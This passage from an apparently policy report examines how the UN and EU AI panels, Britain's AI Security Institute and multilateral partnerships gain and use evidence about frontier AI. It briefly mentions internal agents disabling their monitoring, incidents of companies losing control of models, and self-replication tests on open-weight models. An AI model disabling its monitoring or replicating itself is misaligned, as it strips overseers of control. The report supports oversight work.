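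The panel can't set rules, inspect a company or even recommend a policy, and a government that dislikes its report can ignore it. The worry about its authority is therefore hard to justify.

The complaint about selection is fairer. The UN published its criteria and held an open call. Guterres said that 2,600 candidates then went through an independent review, but the reviewers were the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. All three belong to the UN system, and the last also coordinates the panel's staff. The UN could easily have published a short explanation of why it chose each member. As for authoritarian influence, the limit of two members per nationality gives China the same number of seats as the United States, and members promise not to take instructions from any government. Some may still feel pressure at home, but two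 or three members would struggle to steer a group of 40.

American opposition will probably limit what the panel can find out more than what it writes. Most frontier AI companies are American, and the White House has already shown that it can make them delay sharing a model with Britain's AI Security Institute. A company that wants to stay on good terms with Washington has little reason to help a panel that Washington voted against. The International AI Safety Report has a similar weakness, because the United States isn't among the 32 countries and organisations it lists as nominating advisers, although China is.

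Other governments want to go further than a panel. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Finland and Norway, backed by 20 other countries and the EU, are leading an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Such a body could monitor little without access to companies' systems, so US resistance would be an even bigger obstacle for it than for the panel.

### Balancing science and politics

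Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, thinks the panel's success depends on how much governments are involved. They need enough involvement to feel that the panel understands their situation, or they won't act on its findings. But if they are so involved that the panel can't publish things they don't want to hear, researchers won't respect it.

In the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run and more influence over nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, and largely won. Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the panel's findings don't need approval from the UN or its member states. That makes the panel faster and freer, but it also means that no government has endorsed the text, and the 117 countries that approved the panel's members never promised to accept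 their conclusions.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an Advisory Council could amend the report and would approve the final version. The council would aim for consensus, but a two-thirds majority would be enough, and the report would include notes of dissenting opinions. This would have prevented a single government from blocking a sentence, as can happen when the IPCC seeks consensus, but two-thirds of governments could still have removed a true but inconvenient finding.

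Because the negotiators couldn't agree on detailed principles, the resolution has no rules for how the panel should settle disagreements or choose evidence. The co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work these out. At the February meeting, Britain urged members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the procedures.

Tucker and colleagues found no such procedures in July. They argue that the preliminary report smooths over disagreement, although documenting it is part of the panel's job. The report documents conflicts between studies better than they suggest. For example, it contrasts research showing a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI with Danish data showing almost no effect. But readers can't tell where the members themselves disagreed, how many were on each side or why.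 A government should draw quite different conclusions from a 38–2 split than from a 22–18 split on a question such as whether humans could lose control of AI.

The simplest remedy would be to let any group of, say, five members add a signed paragraph of dissent. The threshold would stop one member from filling the report with objections, and the signatures would let readers look up the dissenters' interests. Some scientists prefer a united text because dissent could give governments an excuse to do nothing. But hidden disagreement tends to come out eventually, and it does more damage to a panel that seemed to claim unanimity.

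Money is another source of influence. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, funded or otherwise supported the panel's first months. Tucker and colleagues note that the report gives no amounts or conditions. They recommend a common fund, so that no donor's money pays for a particular piece of work. The resolution invites private-sector contributions, provided they are publicly disclosed. Accepting money from a frontier AI company would be a serious mistake even with full disclosure, given what the panel has to write about.

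Governments still have one strong form of control over the panel, because the General Assembly may decide its future when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. That review falls in the session that begins in September 2027, a few months after the panel's comprehensive report is due. Members who want the panel to survive may be tempted to avoid offending anyone that year. Guaranteeing the panel's existence for longer would have better protected them from that pressure.

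### Access to confidential evidence

Of the three panels, only the EU's can obtain unpublished information. A member who leads one of its tasks can ask the European Commission to demand documents or information from a developer. A third of the members, currently 20 of 60, must agree first. The lead member must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide. If it approves, only the lead member and two contributors may read the developer's response, for a limited time and through a secure system.

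If the panel suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, a majority of its members (31) can vote to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". Once the office has everything it needs from the panel, it has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model, order the company to act or close the alert.

These are useful powers, but the AI Office controls both. It can refuse a request for information as unnecessary or disproportionate, though it must give the panel its reasons and report its decisions to a board of EU member states. The panel also has to explain why it needs documents it hasn't seen. Defendants who wanted to examine DNA software had the same problem, but the panel is better placed because it must persuade a regulator with similar aims rather than a judge weighing a company's objections.

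The public gains less from the panel. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions, except where they would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests, but the regulation doesn't explicitly require it to publish alerts. Yearly figures on how many requests and alerts the panel made, and how many the AI Office acted on, would show whether the panel's powers had any effect in practice, without revealing confidential information.

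It is too early to judge how the panel will use them, because the Commission appointed its members only in June 2026. It convened a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies lost control of models, and the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members first met in person on 23 November. The Commission's current questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents would be a natural first case, since the answers will be technical and the AI Office will need help interpreting them.

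The UN panel couldn't simply copy this design. No regulator backs the panel, and an American company would be reluctant to show its secrets to experts from 37 countries, including China and Russia. Confidential evidence also fits badly with the panel's main purpose of giving everyone an account they can check.

The panel could get part of the benefit indirectly. The resolution lets it consult outside experts informally, including some at government institutes or organisations such as METR who already have access to companies' systems. The panel could send them precise questions, such as how often internal agents had disabled their monitoring in the past year, and publish any answers they were free to give. It could also put the same questions to the companies and list those they declined to answer. This would need no new powers, and it would show other governments what to ask for when they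 write their own laws.

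## Building the capacity to use the information

A government that gets an answer from a company still needs people who can judge the answer. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed all three attempts to carry out a simulated cyberattack. A trained evaluator would ask why there were only three attempts, how much computing power the model could use and whether its safeguards were switched off. An official without that training would probably accept the result as reassuring without asking these questions.

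The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Even in advanced economies, most governments don't have the technical staff to understand how quickly AI is changing and adapt their rules. According to the panel, fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. In addition, 118 countries are absent from major AI governance discussions. These figures probably understate the shortage of expertise, because a country can join the discussions and publish a strategy without employing anyone who could check a safety test.

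Governments need this expertise as customers too. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) warn that governments could come to rely on AI for diplomacy and security while both they and their suppliers have reasons to keep the details secret. They screened nearly 80,000 research records, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 papers on evaluating AI for such work. They argue that developers need to provide access and governments need to build the capacity to use it.

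### What Britain spends

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says it has £66 million in yearly funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. In October the government promised it another £120 million ($161 million), according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News. If that were spread over three years, it would raise the yearly budget by about 60%.

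At the same exchange rate, £66 million is about $89 million. It would be fairer to compare this with what a frontier AI company spends on testing its models and researching their safety than with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model, since the institute doesn't train such models. Companies don't seem to publish what they spend on testing and safety research, but a disclosure law could easily require them to.

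If the £1.5 billion of machines in Britain's main public AI computing programmes last five years, they provide about £300 million ($400 million) of computing a year, ignoring electricity and staff. That is roughly the cost of training one leading model, and the institute has to share the machines with other researchers.

### Hiring and exchanging staff

A government with its own technical staff can run its own tests instead of just reading the company's results. Britain's institute recruited several of its leaders from the industry. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute also publishes its testing software, Inspect, so countries that can't afford such a team can use some of its work.

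Even this institute has few staff for the work it covers. It lists seven example research areas, from cyberattacks to AI's influence on people's opinions. If it divided 100 people equally among them, each area would have about 14 to cover several companies and frequent new models. Staff who came from companies may also go back to them, which creates a conflict of interest. A cooling-off period would reduce this conflict but make recruitment harder.

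Secondments, in which staff work temporarily for another organisation, are a cheaper way to build expertise. They are safer between national institutes than between companies and regulators. An official who spends a year at another country's institute brings useful skills home, while a company employee who spends a year with a regulator also learns what the regulator is worried about. In October Britain and Canada agreed only to explore staff exchanges between their institutes, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

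### Public computing for researchers

Canada also joined Europe's shared supercomputing programme in October. *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) says this will give Canadian researchers and businesses access to JUPITER, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. JUPITER opened in Germany in 2025 with about 24,000 AI chips.

*The Closing Window* estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips but that running one takes only a few. JUPITER might therefore be able to train a large model if one project had the whole machine for months, but no project is likely to get that because many fields of science share it. JUPITER has more than enough power for researchers to run existing models, modify them and repeat each other's experiments.

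Delays in getting access to public computing may be a bigger problem than the amount available. If a researcher waits six months for computing time, the model they planned to study may no longer be close to the frontier. Public computing centres could reserve a small share of their machines for urgent safety research and approve those requests within days. Researchers would still need the company's permission to study a closed model's weights.

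### Research credits and special access

Companies can also give researchers credits to pay for queries, or access to versions of a model that the public can't use. In June, for example, OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards. This help costs a government little and can answer questions that an open-weight model can't.

Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab shows how much companies can contribute. The government is investing £100 million, and EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources. If they provide all of it, they will supply two-thirds of the lab's total.

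Credits can't pay a biologist's salary, and they cost the company that gives them less than their face value. A lab that depends on them may also hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses its suppliers. The companies could protect the lab by committing their support for a fixed number of years and giving up any say over what it publishes. A public research council could distribute the credits for university researchers, so that a company couldn't favour friendly academics.

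### Studying open-weight models

Once researchers have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't take it back. According to *The Closing Window*, the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The two Chinese groups that tested for self-replication could use Meta's and Alibaba's models because the weights were public. Anyone can repeat their experiments as long as somebody keeps a copy of the weights.

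Small teams can sometimes learn things that the companies don't know. The UN panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text, and that safeguards may not fit local kinds of misuse. It gives the example of an East African scam that uses mobile money and local languages. A few researchers in Nairobi could develop a test for this on an open model and then put the same questions to closed ones. They would then have information that OpenAI or Google needed, and could trade it for better access.

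Open models are a much poorer guide to other questions about closed ones.

| Question about a closed model | What research on an open-weight model can show |
|---|---|
| Could it do a particular dangerous task? | If an open model can, the closed one probably can too, but an open model's failure proves little |
| Would a method for detecting deception work on it? | Whether the method works on a similar model |
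| What data did the company train it on? | Almost nothing |
| Do the company's filters and monitoring work? | Almost nothing, because they are separate from the weights |
| How do people use it? | Nothing |
| Does the company have a stronger version in internal use? | Nothing |

Open weights let outsiders learn more about a model, but they also create an information gap because nobody has a full record of how the model is used. When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, the developer can't see what they do or intervene if they misuse it. The UN panel adds that users can remove an open model's safeguards by training it further.

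### Sharing an institute

The EU's AI Office is the closest thing to a working pooled institute. It acts for 27 countries, many of which would struggle to fund a serious testing team. Even a small member such as Malta benefits from the office's power to demand documents from OpenAI. Other regions can't easily copy this arrangement because it works through laws and courts that EU members already share.

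Looser partnerships are easier to set up. Britain and Canada plan to share information on frontier risks, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. In November Britain and Norway agreed to exchange testing methods and knowledge of advanced models, but the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the agreement creates no legal obligations. The Australian Government describes a similar agreement with Canada to conduct joint research and exchange information on evaluations.

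Partnerships spread the cost of testing, but they can also leave several countries dependent on the same decision in Washington. When the White House held up the British institute's access in September, any country relying on British results would have had to wait too.

The Nordic and Baltic countries might be a good place to try a shared institute. These eight countries already work together closely, and one well-staffed team would probably be more useful than eight tiny ones. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs their digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

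### The Finland–Norway call

A government without a frontier company at home can't summon the chief executive or inspect the offices. It controls access to its market and its public contracts, but a single small country's business matters little to a company like OpenAI, so the obvious answer is to act with other governments.

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched a joint appeal at the UN. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the president of the European Commission and leaders from 20 countries, including Kenya, Germany, Singapore and South Africa. Neither the United States nor China was on that list. By 28 October, 29 countries had joined, according to Bello.

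The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when models cross capability thresholds.

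The call is useful mainly as a statement of what these governments want. Its first demand is addressed to companies, but only governments can make testing mandatory, and many of the signatories haven't done so. Bello points out that countries can't respond together when a model crosses a threshold if they haven't defined the threshold and don't know the model has crossed it. They would need a common test and information about internal models before the proposed institution could do much.

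The second demand is easier to meet, and some governments and companies have begun to act on it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed on 9 November, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI weren't among them. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols and stress-test results.

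A repository like this could be the cheapest source of comparable evidence for a country with no institute. Its value will depend on who decides what is sensitive. If each company decides for itself, the repository could fill with reassuring results. Companies could reduce this problem by listing every evaluation they ran, including those whose results they withheld.

### Canada and the EU

Two days before a Canada-EU summit in Montréal, Bello argued that Canada and the EU should use it to jointly demand visibility into frontier AI. Her main reason is that outsiders can't see the internal models most likely to cross a dangerous threshold.

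Canada and the EU would complement each other. The EU can legally demand information from companies that sell models there, while Canada has a safety institute and belongs to Five Eyes, which has no EU members. Companies would also find it harder to ignore a joint request than one from Canada alone.

At the summit, Canada and the European Union (2026) agreed to work together on the infrastructure behind AI, including cloud services, computing, data and models. In an earlier memorandum, which EUbusiness describes, they had committed to support researchers' access to computing. Both commitments are worthwhile, but more computing won't let either side see what a company is running internally.

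Canada is working towards becoming the EU's first associate member, and the two sides will settle the terms over the coming months. The terms could include a secure way for the AI Office to share with Canada's institute what it learns from companies. The EU would first have to make sure its confidentiality rules allowed this, and companies would probably object, but the arrangement would give Canada much of the benefit of the EU's powers without a new law of its own.

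A more ambitious option is for governments to build their own frontier model. In March, Canada and Norway said in their *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (Government of Canada, 2026) that they would explore working together on frontier models designed around safety. Officials could see everything about a model their governments had paid for, and their staff would learn how developers make decisions. But the project could cost a billion dollars or more, and it would provide only indirect evidence of what companies' models can do. If visibility is the main goal, the governments would probably achieve more by spending that money on evaluators.

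### A UN network and fund

The poorest countries have little to contribute to a partnership, so they need outside help. In its 2024 report, the UN's advisory body on AI proposed a capacity development network that would link training centres around the world and give officials and researchers access to expertise, computing and data. It also proposed a global fund that would collect money and other contributions from governments and companies and distribute them partly through the network. The UN Secretary-General has since proposed a Global Fund on AI, which the UN panel says may help.

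Most requests to such a fund would be for using AI in areas like farming, health and education. That is reasonable, because a country with unreliable electricity has more urgent needs than model evaluation. But oversight could easily get nothing unless the fund reserves a share for it. Even ten trained people in a regional centre could help a dozen governments by reading companies' reports, testing models in local languages and telling ministers which foreign results to trust.

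Contributions of computing or model access from AI companies would raise the same concerns as in the British biosecurity lab. The fund could accept them for hospitals and schools but pay for oversight work only with public money.

### Does wider sharing make theft more likely?

Every additional organisation with secret information is another target for spies and criminals. Suppose 20 institutes hold the same secrets, and each has an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year. The chance of at least one serious leak that year is then about 33%. The real probabilities are unknown, but a government shouldn't dismiss this objection to sharing information more widely just because companies find it convenient.

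How much it matters depends on what the institutes share. *The Closing Window* describes releasing a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because people can easily copy the weights and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. That is a strong reason not to give 20 institutes the weights of such a model, and to test a model thoroughly before making its weights public. Supervised access on a company's own computers is much safer, since the company can end it at any time.

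Most countries don't need the model weights. Institutes could share warnings about vulnerable systems widely but limit working attack code to the few that need it to check repairs. Training officials or publishing test methods carries even less risk.

Public computing raises a different concern. *The Closing Window* warns that if AI chips spread too widely, governments may be unable to track them and restrain dangerous development later. This concern favors pooling computing resources, because one large shared supercomputer is easier to monitor than dozens of small national clusters.
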